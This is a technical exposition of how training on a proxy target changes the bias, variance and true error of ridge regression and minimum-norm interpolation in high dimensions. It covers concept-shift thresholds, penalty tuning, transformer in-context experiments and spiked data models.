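# Training on a proxy target in high-dimensional regression: how the wrong target changes bias, variance and true error

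## Proxy and true targets: the setting and the parts of the error

In supervised learning, the quantity that a model's makers want to predict, called the true target, is often slow or expensive to collect. They therefore train the model on labels from a proxy target, which is easier to record. For example, a video site that wants to predict which films its viewers will enjoy may train on minutes watched. The model's error on the true target depends on how far the proxy is from the true target, the number of training examples and the fitting method, and errors from these sources can partly cancel.

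AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They care about training on proxy targets because training signals such as human ratings are proxies for those goals. They can calculate the resulting error exactly in high-dimensional linear regression, where there are about as many features as training examples, or more.

### Linear regression with many features

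Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of measurements. Each example consists of d numbers, the features, which form a vector x, and a label

y = xᵀβ + ε,

where β is a vector of d coefficients and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². A target of this form is well-specified: apart from independent noise, it is an exact linear function of the observed features. The features have mean zero, and their covariance matrix Σ records how much each of them varies and how they vary together. If all features are uncorrelated and have variance one, Σ is the identity matrix. In general a mistake v in the coefficients costs vᵀΣv in mean squared prediction error, for which ‖v‖²_Σ is a shorthand. A mistake along a direction in which the data hardly vary is therefore cheap.

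Suppose there are n training examples, with their features in the rows of a matrix X and their labels in a vector Y. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on these examples. When d exceeds n that rule no longer settles the matter, because infinitely many coefficient vectors reproduce every training label. Ridge regression settles it with a penalty on length. It minimises

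(1/n)‖Y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

over all vectors b, which gives the fitted vector β̂ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹XᵀY. The other common choice is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest of all the vectors that fit the labels exactly. It is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero. It is also where gradient descent on the squared error ends up if it starts from zero, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, recall, and this is one reason why people who study neural networks take an interest in it.

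Both methods pull the fitted coefficients towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. Ridge regression does this through its penalty. The minimum-norm interpolator has no penalty, but it also shrinks the coefficients once d exceeds n. The examples then span only n of the d dimensions and carry no information about the others, so the shortest vector that fits them has no component in those other dimensions.

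The ratio c = d/n is called the aspect ratio, a term that Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, take from random matrix theory. The model is overparameterised when c > 1. The theory lets d and n grow together while c stays constant, and in that limit the error no longer depends on which training set was drawn. The limit is also a good approximation at modest sizes. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues with 200 examples, the errors lie close to the curves from their formulas.

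The formulas describe the excess risk, which is the expected squared error on new data, measured against the true target, minus the label noise that no model could predict. If β* is the coefficient vector of the true target, the excess risk of a fitted vector β̂ is ‖β̂ − β*‖²_Σ.

### The error when the labels are the right ones

Take first the case with no proxy, where the labels come from the true coefficients β, the features have equal variance and there is no ridge penalty. Hastie and colleagues give the limiting excess risk as

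σ²c/(1 − c) for c below 1,

‖β‖²(1 − 1/c) + σ²/(c − 1) for c above 1.

When c < 1, the fitted coefficients are right on average, and all the error comes from the scatter that label noise causes around that average. When c > 1, the error has another term because the training examples span only a fraction n/d = 1/c of the dimensions. The fit misses the part of β outside that span, which on average accounts for a fraction 1 − 1/c of β's squared length.

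With ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these values:

| c | Missed part of β | Label noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 5, so fitting is worse than not fitting between c = 5/6 and c = 1.25. The risk is infinite at c = 1. Beyond that it falls to a minimum near c = 1.8, then rises slowly towards 5 as the training data span a smaller and smaller part of the feature space. This fall is the second descent in double descent, a pattern found in many models, where the test error first falls as the model grows, rises to a peak where the model can just fit all its training labels, and then falls again. The baseline case lacks the first descent because its risk rises from zero between c = 0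 and c = 1.

The same curve implies that collecting more data can increase the excess risk, as Nakkiran (2019) shows in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* by keeping d constant and varying n. With 1,000 features and the values in the table, going from 556 examples to 909 triples the excess risk, from about 3.5 to about 10.5. Reducing it to 1 takes 2,000 examples.

The peak at c = 1 comes from noise in the training labels. Nakkiran writes the fitted vector as β̂ = X⁺Xβ + X⁺ε, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X and ε now stands for the noise in all the training labels. The first term is the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs, so it is never longer than β. The second term can become very large near n = d, because the pseudo-inverse divides by the singular values of X, which measure how far the training data spread in each direction, and the smallest of these is then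 close to zero. When one example is added to d − 1 others, nearly all of the new input lies within the span of the old ones, and only a small component points in the one missing direction. Fitting the new label, including its noise, through that small component requires a huge coefficient.

In *Memorizing without overfitting*, Rocks and Mehta (2020) used simulations to compare the spread of the training data with that of new data along the worst-sampled direction that the training set still covered. The ratio was 0.7 with fewer features than examples, 0.006 at c = 1, and 1.9 with more features than examples. In the last case, each input points largely in its own direction, so some directions are not sampled at all but hardly any are sampled badly. The single peak at c = 1 is a feature of the equal-variance case. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) traces it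 to a single degeneracy in the data matrix and cites work in which covariances with several well-separated scales produce several peaks.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to practice. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak. For equal-variance features the best penalty is λ = cσ²/‖β‖², and with the table's numbers Dobriban and Wager's formula then gives an excess risk of about 1.8 at c = 1, instead of infinity. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is mostly a laboratory phenomenon, because practitioners regularise their models, if only by stopping training early, and because studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, still consider it poorly understood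 in modern deep learning. In their experiments, ordinary gradient training produced a sharp peak, while an approximation to Bayesian averaging produced no pronounced one. The peak is mainly a nuisance for studying proxies, because near c = 1 the variance of an unpenalised fit is so large that the choice between two equally noisy targets makes little relative difference to the total error.

### Splitting the error when the labels come from a proxy

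Now let the training labels come from a proxy target with coefficients β_p, while the excess risk still refers to β*. When the labels depend on the inputs in one way during training and in another way during use, and the distribution of the inputs stays the same, the change is called concept shift; training on a proxy has the same mathematics. Write m for the average of β̂ over many training sets. Then

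β̂ − β* = (β̂ − m) + (m − β_p) + (β_p − β*).

To get the excess risk, square this sum, with Σ as the weight, and average. Only β̂ − m varies from one training set to the next, and its average is zero, so its products with the other two brackets drop out. Their product with each other stays. The expected excess risk is therefore

E‖β̂ − m‖²_Σ + ‖m − β_p‖²_Σ + ‖β_p − β*‖²_Σ + 2(m − β_p)ᵀΣ(β_p − β*).

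The first term is the variance, the scatter of the fit around its own average. Next comes the shrinkage bias, the distance by which the average fit falls short of the proxy coefficients. The third term is the proxy gap, the error that would remain if the model learned the proxy perfectly. The last is a cross term between shrinkage and gap, and unlike the others it can be negative. (Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, also arrive at four terms, but for a target that a linear model cannot fit, and their terms are different quantities.)

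*Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) works out two extremes that show how the terms trade off. With unlimited data and a vanishing penalty, the variance, shrinkage and cross terms disappear, leaving only the proxy gap. With no data, ridge regression returns the zero vector and the excess risk is ‖β*‖²_Σ. If the proxy gap is larger than ‖β*‖²_Σ, learning the proxy perfectly gives a higher excess risk than using no data.

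An example with one feature of variance one shows how the cross term affects the error. Suppose the proxy coefficient is β_p = 1, the average fit is m = 0.7, and the true coefficient is β* = 0.5. The shrinkage bias is (−0.3)² = 0.09, the proxy gap is 0.5² = 0.25, and the cross term is 2 × (−0.3) × 0.5 = −0.30. Excluding variance, the excess risk is 0.09 + 0.25 − 0.30 = 0.04. It is small because the proxy overstates the feature's effect and shrinkage corrects most of the overstatement. If the true coefficient is 1.5 instead, the proxy gap is still 0.25, but the proxy now understates the effect and shrinkage increases the error, so the total is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.64.

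In many dimensions, this cancellation is usually partial. Suppose that the features have equal variance and that shrinkage scales all the proxy coefficients by the same factor s, so that m = sβ_p. The cross term is then −2(1 − s)β_pᵀ(β_p − β*), which is negative only if the proxy coefficients are too large along their own direction, that is, if β_pᵀβ* < ‖β_p‖². Shrinkage cannot cancel any part of the gap at right angles to β_p, because it shortens β_p without turning it towards β*. For the minimum-norm interpolator above c = 1, s is 1/c, so shrinkage increases with overparameterisation.

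A developer who tests the model on held-out proxy-labelled examples measures only part of the true error. Those labels come from β_p, so the expected test error is the sum of the label noise, the variance and the shrinkage bias, without the proxy gap or the cross term. In both scalar cases it is 0.09 plus variance and noise, although the true errors are 0.04 and 0.64. Tuning on this test can also increase the true error. If there is enough data to keep the variance small, tuning leads to a weaker penalty, which moves m from 0.7 towards 1. Moving m all the way to 1 lowers the true error from 0.64 to 0.25 if the proxy understates the effect, but raises it from 0.04 to 0.25 if the proxy overstates it. The developer cannot find out which case applies by collecting more proxy labels, and needs at least a few true labels or some outside knowledge of the direction in which the proxy errs.

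### Does a proxy change the variance?

Two results on this question look contradictory, but both are correct, because the papers average over different things when they define m. Nguyen and colleagues find that concept shift affects the bias and leaves the variance unchanged. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) studies training on surrogate labels, which are produced by another model, and the variance-like term in its risk formula contains that model's coefficients.

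The first definition holds the training inputs fixed and varies only the label noise. The average m then includes whatever the fit recovers of β_p from those inputs, and the variance comes only from the noise. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the variance is σ²/n times the trace of Σ̂⁺Σ, where Σ̂⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the sample covariance matrix. This variance does not depend on any coefficient vector. Hastie and colleagues use this definition, as do Nguyen and colleagues.

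The second definition averages over the inputs as well. Above c = 1 each training set spans a different part of the feature space and so catches a different part of β_p, and this too counts as scatter. It grows with the squared length of β_p. Nakkiran and Rocks and Mehta define variance in this way, and for equal-variance features the second term of Ildiz and colleagues reduces to the same expression. With inputs of equal variance, no penalty and c above 1, the two accounts look like this, with numbers for c = 2, ‖β_p‖² = 5 and σ² = 1:

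| Definition | Variance | Shrinkage bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs fixed | σ²/(c − 1) = 1 | (1 − 1/c)‖β_p‖² = 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Inputs random | σ²/(c − 1) + (1/c)(1 − 1/c)‖β_p‖² = 2.25 | (1 − 1/c)²‖β_p‖² = 1.25 | 3.5 |

The two definitions divide the error differently between variance and shrinkage bias, but the sum of these two terms is the same, and a test on proxy labels measures them together. The other terms are also the same under both definitions. The proxy gap does not contain m, and the cross term contains m only to the first power, so it does not matter whether we average over the inputs before or after computing it. The variance does not depend on β* under either definition. Under the second, however, a proxy can affect the variance by changing the length of the vector that the model is trying to recover.

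*Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) proves that averaging over only some of the sources of randomness always overstates the bias and understates the variance. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same observation about fixed inputs. Rocks and Mehta think the choice of definition matters, and they object that holding the inputs fixed in training but not in testing creates an artificial mismatch between the two. In a two-layer network with random first-layer weights, the fixed-input definition makes the bias diverge at the peak. Under the standard definition, the bias falls steadily as the network grows and only the variance diverges. The two definitions therefore give different explanations for the same error.

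Older statistical work uses the term "fixed inputs" in another sense. In this view, which *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset, 2017) calls "Fixed-X", the inputs are nonrandom in both training and prediction. Moving from this setting to random inputs increases both the bias and the variance of least squares, so the rule that fixed inputs overstate the bias does not apply to that comparison.

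The derivation so far assumed that both targets are well-specified. A proxy can raise the variance under either definition if it also depends on something that the model cannot observe and that is independent of the features it can observe. Minutes watched, for example, may depend on whether the viewer fell asleep. Hastie and colleagues show that such a component acts on the fit exactly as extra label noise does. If it has variance s², then σ² + s² replaces σ² in the variance. At c = 0.9, with σ² = 1 and s² = 1, the variance doubles from 9 to 18, even if the observable part of the proxy matches the true target perfectly and the proxy gap is zero. An unobservable component of the true target instead leaves the training labels unchanged and adds a constant to the true error that no amount of data removes.

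Rocks and Mehta found the same inflation when the part the model cannot fit is a nonlinear function of the observed features. They fitted a linear model at c = 1 to noiseless labels generated from an S-shaped curve. The model overfitted badly, as though the labels had been noisy, but it did not do so when the noiseless labels came from a straight line. Rocks and Mehta average over the inputs, so they count this error as variance. If the inputs are held fixed, the values of the nonlinear function are fixed too, and the same error counts as bias.

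## Ridge regression when the true coefficients are rotated or rescaled

The four-term split holds for any fitting method, but it doesn't show how the terms change together as a developer collects more proxy labels. Nguyen and colleagues study this for ridge regression when the true coefficients are a rotated or rescaled version of the proxy's. For features of equal variance, they find a sharp threshold. If the true and proxy coefficients are close enough, more proxy labels always lower the true error; otherwise, more labels always raise it. This threshold depends on how the developer sets the ridge penalty, and a different way of setting it removes the harm.

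### Where the shift enters the error

Write Σ̂ = XᵀX/n for the sample covariance matrix, hold the training inputs fixed and average over the label noise. The average ridge fit is then Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β_p, which is the same as β_p − λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β_p. Its squared distance from β* is the bias B, and the scatter around it is the variance V:

B = λ²‖(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β_p‖²_Σ − 2λβ_pᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(β_p − β*) + ‖β_p − β*‖²_Σ

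V = (σ²/n) tr[ΣΣ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻²]

The terms of B are, in order, the shrinkage bias, the cross term and the proxy gap. Only the last two contain β*, and V contains neither coefficient vector, so at a given penalty the shift affects only the bias B.

When d and n grow together, the random matrix Σ̂ drops out. Nguyen and colleagues derive the limit for Gaussian features. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, obtain the same limit without assuming Gaussian features or a linear relation between features and labels, and their version is easier to read:

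B = (1 + v)μ²β_pᵀΣ(Σ + μI)⁻²β_p − 2μβ_pᵀΣ(Σ + μI)⁻¹(β_p − β*) + ‖β_p − β*‖²_Σ

V = σ²v

Here μ solves μ = λ + μ(c/d) tr[Σ(Σ + μI)⁻¹], and v = T/(1 − T) with T = (c/d) tr[Σ²(Σ + μI)⁻²]. The effective penalty μ is the ridge penalty that would shrink the average fit by the same amount if data were unlimited. When λ > 0, μ is larger than λ because limited data also shrinks the fit, and it falls towards λ as n grows.

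### The threshold for features of equal variance

Let κ = ‖β*‖/‖β_p‖, and let θ be the angle between β* and β_p. With no data, the excess risk is κ²‖β_p‖², and with unlimited data and a vanishing penalty, it is the proxy gap, (1 − 2κcosθ + κ²)‖β_p‖². The proxy gap is smaller than the no-data risk only if κcosθ is greater than 1/2.

Comparing the two extremes is enough if the risk moves steadily from one to the other. Whether it does depends on the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues use the best penalty for predicting the proxy, λ = cσ²/‖β_p‖², which a developer can approximate by cross-validation (fitting on one part of the training data and testing on the rest). This penalty also removes the double-descent peak, so any rise in error with more data must come from the shift.

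At this penalty the whole curve follows from a short calculation. Let s = 1/(1 + μ), so that the fit, averaged over training sets, is sβ_p. The factor s rises from 0 with no data to 1 with unlimited data. If the noise is Gaussian and the proxy coefficients could point in any direction with equal probability, no other method predicts the proxy better on average than ridge regression with this λ. Multiplying the fit by a constant therefore cannot improve it, which is possible only if its expected squared length is s‖β_p‖². The excess risk measured against the proxy is then

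R_p = ‖β_p‖² − 2s‖β_p‖² + s‖β_p‖² = (1 − s)‖β_p‖².

This is the sum of variance and shrinkage bias, and the cross term is −2(1 − κcosθ)R_p. Adding the proxy gap gives

excess risk = ‖β_p − β*‖² + (2κcosθ − 1)R_p.

More proxy data always reduces R_p, the error on proxy-labelled test data. Above the threshold of 1/2, the bracket is positive and the true error falls too. Below the threshold, the bracket is negative and the true error rises as R_p falls. At exactly 1/2, the true error does not depend on sample size.

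The next table gives the excess risk in units of ‖β_p‖² for a pure rotation (κ = 1), with noise as strong as the signal (σ² = ‖β_p‖²).

| Examples per feature | s | θ = 0° | θ = 45° | θ = 60° | θ = 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.43 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.48 |

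A point that moves from the origin along β_p gets closer to β* until it has covered a fraction κcosθ of the way. It then moves away, and at 2κcosθ it is as far from β* as it was at the start. If κcosθ is below 1/2, β_p itself is therefore farther from β* than the origin is. In that case even a little data does not help, although with a small s the average fit has covered only the useful first part of the path. Individual fits scatter around the average, so their mean squared length is s‖β_p‖² instead of s²‖β_p‖², and this scatter adds more error than the small step in a useful direction removes.

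Nguyen and colleagues consider three kinds of shift. If the true coefficient vector is a shortened copy of the proxy's, more data hurts when the true vector is less than half as long. If the two vectors have equal lengths but different directions, more data hurts when the angle between them exceeds 60°. In the third kind, some features are robust, meaning they have the same coefficient in both targets, and the rest have no effect on the true target. Then κ and cosθ both equal √q, where q is the share of robust features, and more data helps only if q is greater than one half.

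The amount of noise affects how quickly the error moves between its two extremes, but not where the threshold lies. Nguyen and colleagues call this remarkable. It holds only because the penalty adapts to the noise. For the minimum-norm interpolator above c = 1, which has no penalty, the same formulas give an excess risk of

[κ² − (2κcosθ − 1)/c]‖β_p‖² + σ²/(c − 1),

so the proxy has to be good enough to make up for the noise as well. With ‖β_p‖² = 5, σ² = 1 and twice as many features as examples, fitting beats predicting zero only if κcosθ is above 0.7.

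### Tuning the penalty on the true target

A proxy at 75° to the true target can still be useful, even though any amount of data from it does harm when the penalty is tuned on the proxy. The harm comes from the penalty, because tuning it on the proxy fits the estimate to the length of β_p, which is far too great when the true target lies at a wide angle.

Suppose the developer has unlimited proxy data and chooses λ to minimise the error on the true target. Ridge regression then returns β_p/(1 + λ), so the developer can scale β_p by any factor r between 0 and 1. The excess risk is (r² − 2rκcosθ + κ²)‖β_p‖², which is smallest at r = κcosθ, where it equals κ²sin²θ‖β_p‖². For κ = 1, in units of ‖β_p‖², this gives 0.50 at 45°, 0.75 at 60° and 0.93 at 75°, compared with 0.59, 1.00 and 1.48 under the proxy-tuned penalty. At 75° the best λ is about 2.9, and the fitted coefficient vector is about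 a quarter as long as β_p. Its excess risk of 0.93 is slightly lower than the 1 obtained by setting every coefficient to zero, so the proxy carries some information about the true target.

Retuning also helps with limited data. At 75°, with noise as strong as the signal, the formulas give 0.98 with one example per feature and 0.94 with ten, compared with 1.18 and 1.43 for the proxy-tuned penalty. With retuning, any proxy with κcosθ above zero is better than none, so the threshold at 1/2 applies to one tuning rule and does not mark where the proxy stops being informative. Patil and colleagues prove more generally that if the penalty is always the best one for the true target, the limiting risk never rises with more data, for any shift in the coefficients and the input covariance.

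The developer can do slightly better still by keeping the proxy-tuned penalty and multiplying the finished fit by κcosθ. The excess risk becomes κ²(1 − s cos²θ)‖β_p‖², which falls with more data at every angle except 90°. At 75° and one example per feature, the excess risk is 0.974, against 0.976 with the retuned penalty. Rescaling also works when the proxy points away from the true target (κcosθ is negative). A positive penalty cannot reverse the fit, so at best it shrinks the fit to zero.

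Both corrections require knowing κcosθ, which cannot be estimated from proxy labels. Patil and colleagues study the best penalty but not how to find it from data. Because κcosθ is a single number, a modest set of true labels may be enough to estimate it, although a developer with such labels can also use them for fitting.

True labels are needed under concept shift but not under covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes and the coefficients stay the same. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, prove that under covariate shift the squared errors of ridge-regularised linear models on the two distributions are linearly related in the high-dimensional limit, so a developer can improve one by tuning on the other. Similarly, Patil and colleagues find that if the coefficients are random and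 equally spread over all directions, the penalty that is best on the training distribution remains best after any covariate shift. Under concept shift, the true error along the proxy-tuned curve is also linear in the proxy error, but the slope is 2κcosθ − 1, which can be negative.

### When the best penalty is negative

If κcosθ is greater than 1, the proxy understates the effects along its own direction, and the best fit is longer than β_p. With unlimited data, the formula r = 1/(1 + λ) then gives a negative λ, which rewards length. For example, if β* = 2β_p, a penalty of −1/2 doubles the fit and reduces the excess risk from ‖β_p‖² to zero. The penalty is usable only down to a limit, which is −(1 − √c)² for equal-variance features and c below 1. Beyond that limit, the fit blows up in the directions in which the training data vary least.

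Patil and colleagues confirm this for finite c. They prove that the best penalty is never negative when there are fewer features than examples and no shift. With a shift in the coefficients and vanishing noise, they prove that it is negative if β* and β_p satisfy an alignment condition, which for equal-variance features amounts to κcosθ > 1. In their example, the features are correlated, there are twice as many examples as features, the noise is very low and β* = 2β_p. The best penalty is positive for predicting the proxy but negative, and close to the lower limit, for predicting the true target.

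Noise raises the bar, because lengthening the fit also amplifies its scatter. For equal-variance features and c below 1, setting the slope of the risk at λ = 0 to zero gives the exact condition

κcosθ > 1 + (σ²/‖β_p‖²) · c/(1 − c)².

When the noise is as strong as the signal, a negative penalty is justified only if κcosθ exceeds 1.12 at ten examples per feature, or 3 at two examples per feature. In noisy problems with little data, even a proxy that understates every effect by half does not justify a negative penalty.

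Patil and colleagues also tried ridge regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with the value of the digit as the label. They created shifts by removing some digits from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 without a shift, 0 when they removed the digits 3 and 4, and −0.48 when they also removed 2. With the best penalty, the error fell steadily as the training set grew from 25 to 200 images, for all five degrees of shift. Removing digits changes the inputs as well as the labels, so this experiment supports the general result about tuning more than it tests concept shift.

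### Shifts in strong and in weak features

When features differ in variance, a single threshold no longer describes the effect of more data. Nguyen and colleagues study the simplest such case, in which half of the features have ten times the variance of the other half. At an effective penalty μ, the average fit recovers a fraction a/(a + μ) of the coefficient of a feature with variance a. If the strong features have variance 1, the weak ones 0.1, and μ is 0.3, the average fit recovers 77% of the strong coefficients and 25% of the weak ones. Weak features take more data to learn, so the harm from a wrong proxy coefficient on a weak feature appears at larger sample sizes.

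The contrast is clearest when the true target does not depend on one half of the features. The next table uses the settings of Nguyen and colleagues, in which both halves contribute equally to the proxy, the noise is as strong as the signal, and the penalty minimises the proxy error. The values are the excess risk from the formulas above, as a fraction of ‖β_p‖²_Σ.

| Examples per feature | Weak features irrelevant to the true target | Strong features irrelevant to the true target |
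|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the weak features are the irrelevant ones, the model first learns the strong features, for which the proxy is right, and the error falls. It later learns the wrong coefficients on the weak features, which undoes the improvement. If the strong features are irrelevant, the error nearly doubles before the model has enough data to learn the weak features, for which the proxy is right. Nguyen and colleagues find the same two shapes, a dip and a hump, for strong but partial shifts and for rotations within one half. In the table's two cases, the early trend would mislead a developer who measured the true error while collecting proxy labels. In the first case, there is reason to stop at around one example per feature. In the second, a training set that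 small is worse than none, and only a much larger one brings the error back down.

### Experiments with transformers and image classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the theory describes a neural network. They used an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The test used in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. They trained the transformer on 2²⁰ (about a million) regression tasks, each with its own random vector of 32 coefficients. In each task, the network received a series of inputs with noisy labels and had to predict the label of the next input.

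For the test they drew 10,000 new tasks. The examples in the input followed β_p, while the correct answer to the final query followed β*. They varied the length of β* in one set of tests and its direction in another, with up to about 1.5 examples per coefficient. The transformer's errors lay close to the theoretical curves for ridge regression in both sets. Under a weak shift, more examples lowered the error, and under a strong one they raised it. (The paper gives the signal-to-noise ratio as 128, whereas the noise variance that it states implies 64. The threshold is the same for both.)

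The agreement is good evidence that the transformer had learned something very close to optimally tuned ridge regression, as earlier work had argued. It is weaker evidence about concept shift in neural networks generally. The network's training included no tasks in which the examples and query followed different coefficients, so it was trained only to fit the examples. Once it makes the same predictions as ridge regression, it must also have the same error against any β*. The experiment also supplied the proxy labels as examples in the model's input. Developers who train on a proxy usually change the model's weights, which this experiment did not test.

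In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave transformers data with strong and weak features, as in the previous table, and shortened the true coefficients of the strong features. Transformers trained on such data behaved like ridge regression with a separate penalty for each feature, proportional to its variance. This penalty has the same effect as rescaling all features to equal variance, so a single threshold applies again. Here κcosθ becomes (1 + κ₊)/2, where κ₊ is the factor by which the strong coefficients shrink. This is never below 1/2, so more examples do not hurt, and the hump disappears. Transformers trained on equal-variance data did show a hump when tested on the uneven data, and it was higher than the theory predicts for an ordinary ridge penalty. The harm from the same shift therefore depends on what the network learned in its original training.

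In the last experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classification method, on 10,000 to 60,000 images from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They then split the test images into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept the high-variance components intact and shuffled the low-variance ones among the images, which preserved their distribution but removed their relationship to the labels. Training on more images raised accuracy when only a few components were shuffled, but lowered it on both datasets when only a few were left intact.

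This matches the theory for weak features, where the model mainly uses additional data to learn coefficients that are no use later. The match is only qualitative, because the theory covers squared error, not classification accuracy. Shuffling also breaks the statistical dependence that remains between components after their correlations are removed. The resulting test images are unlike any in the training set, so the shift is not purely a concept shift. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report tuning a penalty for these classifiers, so part of the decline might be ordinary overfitting to the low-variance components, which a stronger penalty would have reduced.

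## A target the linear model cannot fit: spiked data and four error terms

The results so far mostly assume well-specified targets. Li and Sonthalia drop this assumption and train a linear model on a target that it cannot fit exactly, using data that vary far more in one direction than in the others. In this section the training target and the true target are the same, so there is no proxy gap, and any extra error comes from the mismatch between the target and the model.

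### Data with a spike and a bulk

Each input is a sum x = z + a. The spike z always lies along a fixed unit vector u, and its size varies between examples with variance θ² (θ is no longer an angle). The bulk a has variance τ² in every direction. The covariance matrix of the inputs is then Σ = θ²uuᵀ + τ²I, and the ratio γ = θ²/τ² measures the strength of the spike. Li and Sonthalia study this model partly because such spikes appear in the features that neural networks learn during training.

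For the video site, the features might be the minutes each viewer spends on each of many genres. Heavy viewers watch more of everything, and this shared factor is the spike. The bulk is each viewer's particular tastes.

The label is

y = α_Z zᵀb + α_A aᵀb + ε,

where b is a coefficient vector of length one, ε is label noise with variance σ², and the numbers α_Z and α_A set how strongly the label depends on the spike and on the bulk. If both equal α, the label is αxᵀb + ε and the target is well-specified. If they differ, the label depends on how the input divides into spike and bulk, but the model sees only the sum. Someone's enjoyment of a comedy may depend more on a taste for comedy than on heavy viewing in general, and the minutes of comedy watched mix the two.

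Li and Sonthalia fit the model by least squares, which gives the minimum-norm interpolator when c > 1. They calculate the excess risk in the limit where d and n grow together. In the proof, they treat the spike as a small change to the bulk data matrix, use a known formula for the pseudo-inverse of the changed matrix, and then apply random matrix theory to the bulk.

### Expanding the square

On a new input, the error of a fitted vector β̂, leaving out label noise, is

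(α_Z zᵀb − zᵀβ̂) + (α_A aᵀb − aᵀβ̂).

The spike and the bulk are independent and have mean zero, so the product of the two brackets averages to zero. Squaring the first bracket gives θ²(α_Z bᵀu − uᵀβ̂)². Squaring the second gives τ²‖α_A b − β̂‖², which multiplies out into three terms. The excess risk is therefore the average over training sets of

θ²(α_Z bᵀu − uᵀβ̂)² + τ²‖β̂‖² + α_A²τ²‖b‖² − 2α_Aτ²bᵀβ̂.

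Li and Sonthalia call these terms bias, variance, data noise and target alignment. Their Theorem 5 gives the limit of each, including for new data whose weights or variances differ from those in training.

The bias is the error in the fitted coefficient along the spike, weighted by the variance of the spike. The variance is the squared length of the fitted vector times the bulk variance, which is how much the bulk makes the predictions vary. The data noise is the variance that the bulk contributes to the target, and it does not depend on the fit. The target-alignment term lowers the risk to the extent that the fitted vector points the same way as b.

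"Bias" and "variance" do not have their textbook meanings here. The variance term would be positive even if every training set produced the same fit. The bias term counts only error along u, and even there it leaves out the bulk's share of the variance. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) gives a formula for the textbook quantities. The paper studies models that are repeatedly refitted to their own predictions, and its first fit, before any refitting, is the minimum-norm interpolator in the same spiked model, with b = u. The next table uses c = γ = 10, α_Z = α_A = 1, τ² = 1 and no label noise. The textbook columns average over the inputs as well as the noise.

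| Li and Sonthalia's term | Value | Textbook term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2.03 | Bias | 2.23 |
| Variance | 0.55 | Variance | 0.25 |
| Data noise | 1.00 | | |
| Target alignment | −1.10 | | |
| Sum | 2.48 | Sum | 2.48 |

In Wu and colleagues' formula, the average fit recovers a fraction (1 + γ)/(γ + c) of the coefficient along the spike, here 0.55. The textbook bias is the square of the missing 0.45 times the total variance along u (11). Li and Sonthalia's bias multiplies the same square by the spike variance alone (10). The two biases are nearly equal when the spike is strong, but the two variance terms measure different things however strong it is.

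The table also shows that the target-alignment term is exactly minus twice the variance. This is because, without label noise, the fit to a well-specified target is the projection of b onto the span of the training inputs, and the squared length of a projection equals its inner product with the original vector, so ‖β̂‖² = bᵀβ̂. The target-alignment term therefore cancels the variance and subtracts the same amount again from the data noise. It does not change the bias, which Li and Sonthalia identify as the source of the very large errors described below.

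Below c = 1, a fit to a well-specified target without label noise recovers b exactly, and the target-alignment term then cancels the data noise completely. It is therefore misleading to describe the data noise as irreducible error, as Li and Sonthalia do in their conference slides. When the target is misspecified, the error does have a floor, but it differs in size from the data noise, as a later calculation shows.

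### When alignment with the spike helps

For a well-specified target, Theorem 1 gives the excess risk as

σ²c/(1 − c) for c below 1,

σ²/(c − 1) + α²τ²(1 − 1/c)[1 + (bᵀu)² γ(c² − 2c − γ)/(γ + c)²] for c above 1.

When c is below 1, the spike makes no difference. When c is above 1, the formula differs from the baseline for equal-variance features only in the part that contains (bᵀu)². This number measures how well the target aligns with the spike, from 0 if b is at right angles to u to 1 if b points along u. Li and Sonthalia call alignment beneficial if the risk falls as (bᵀu)² rises, which happens if γ is greater than c(c − 2). For example, if γ equals c, alignment lowers the risk for c between 1 and 3 and raises it for larger c.

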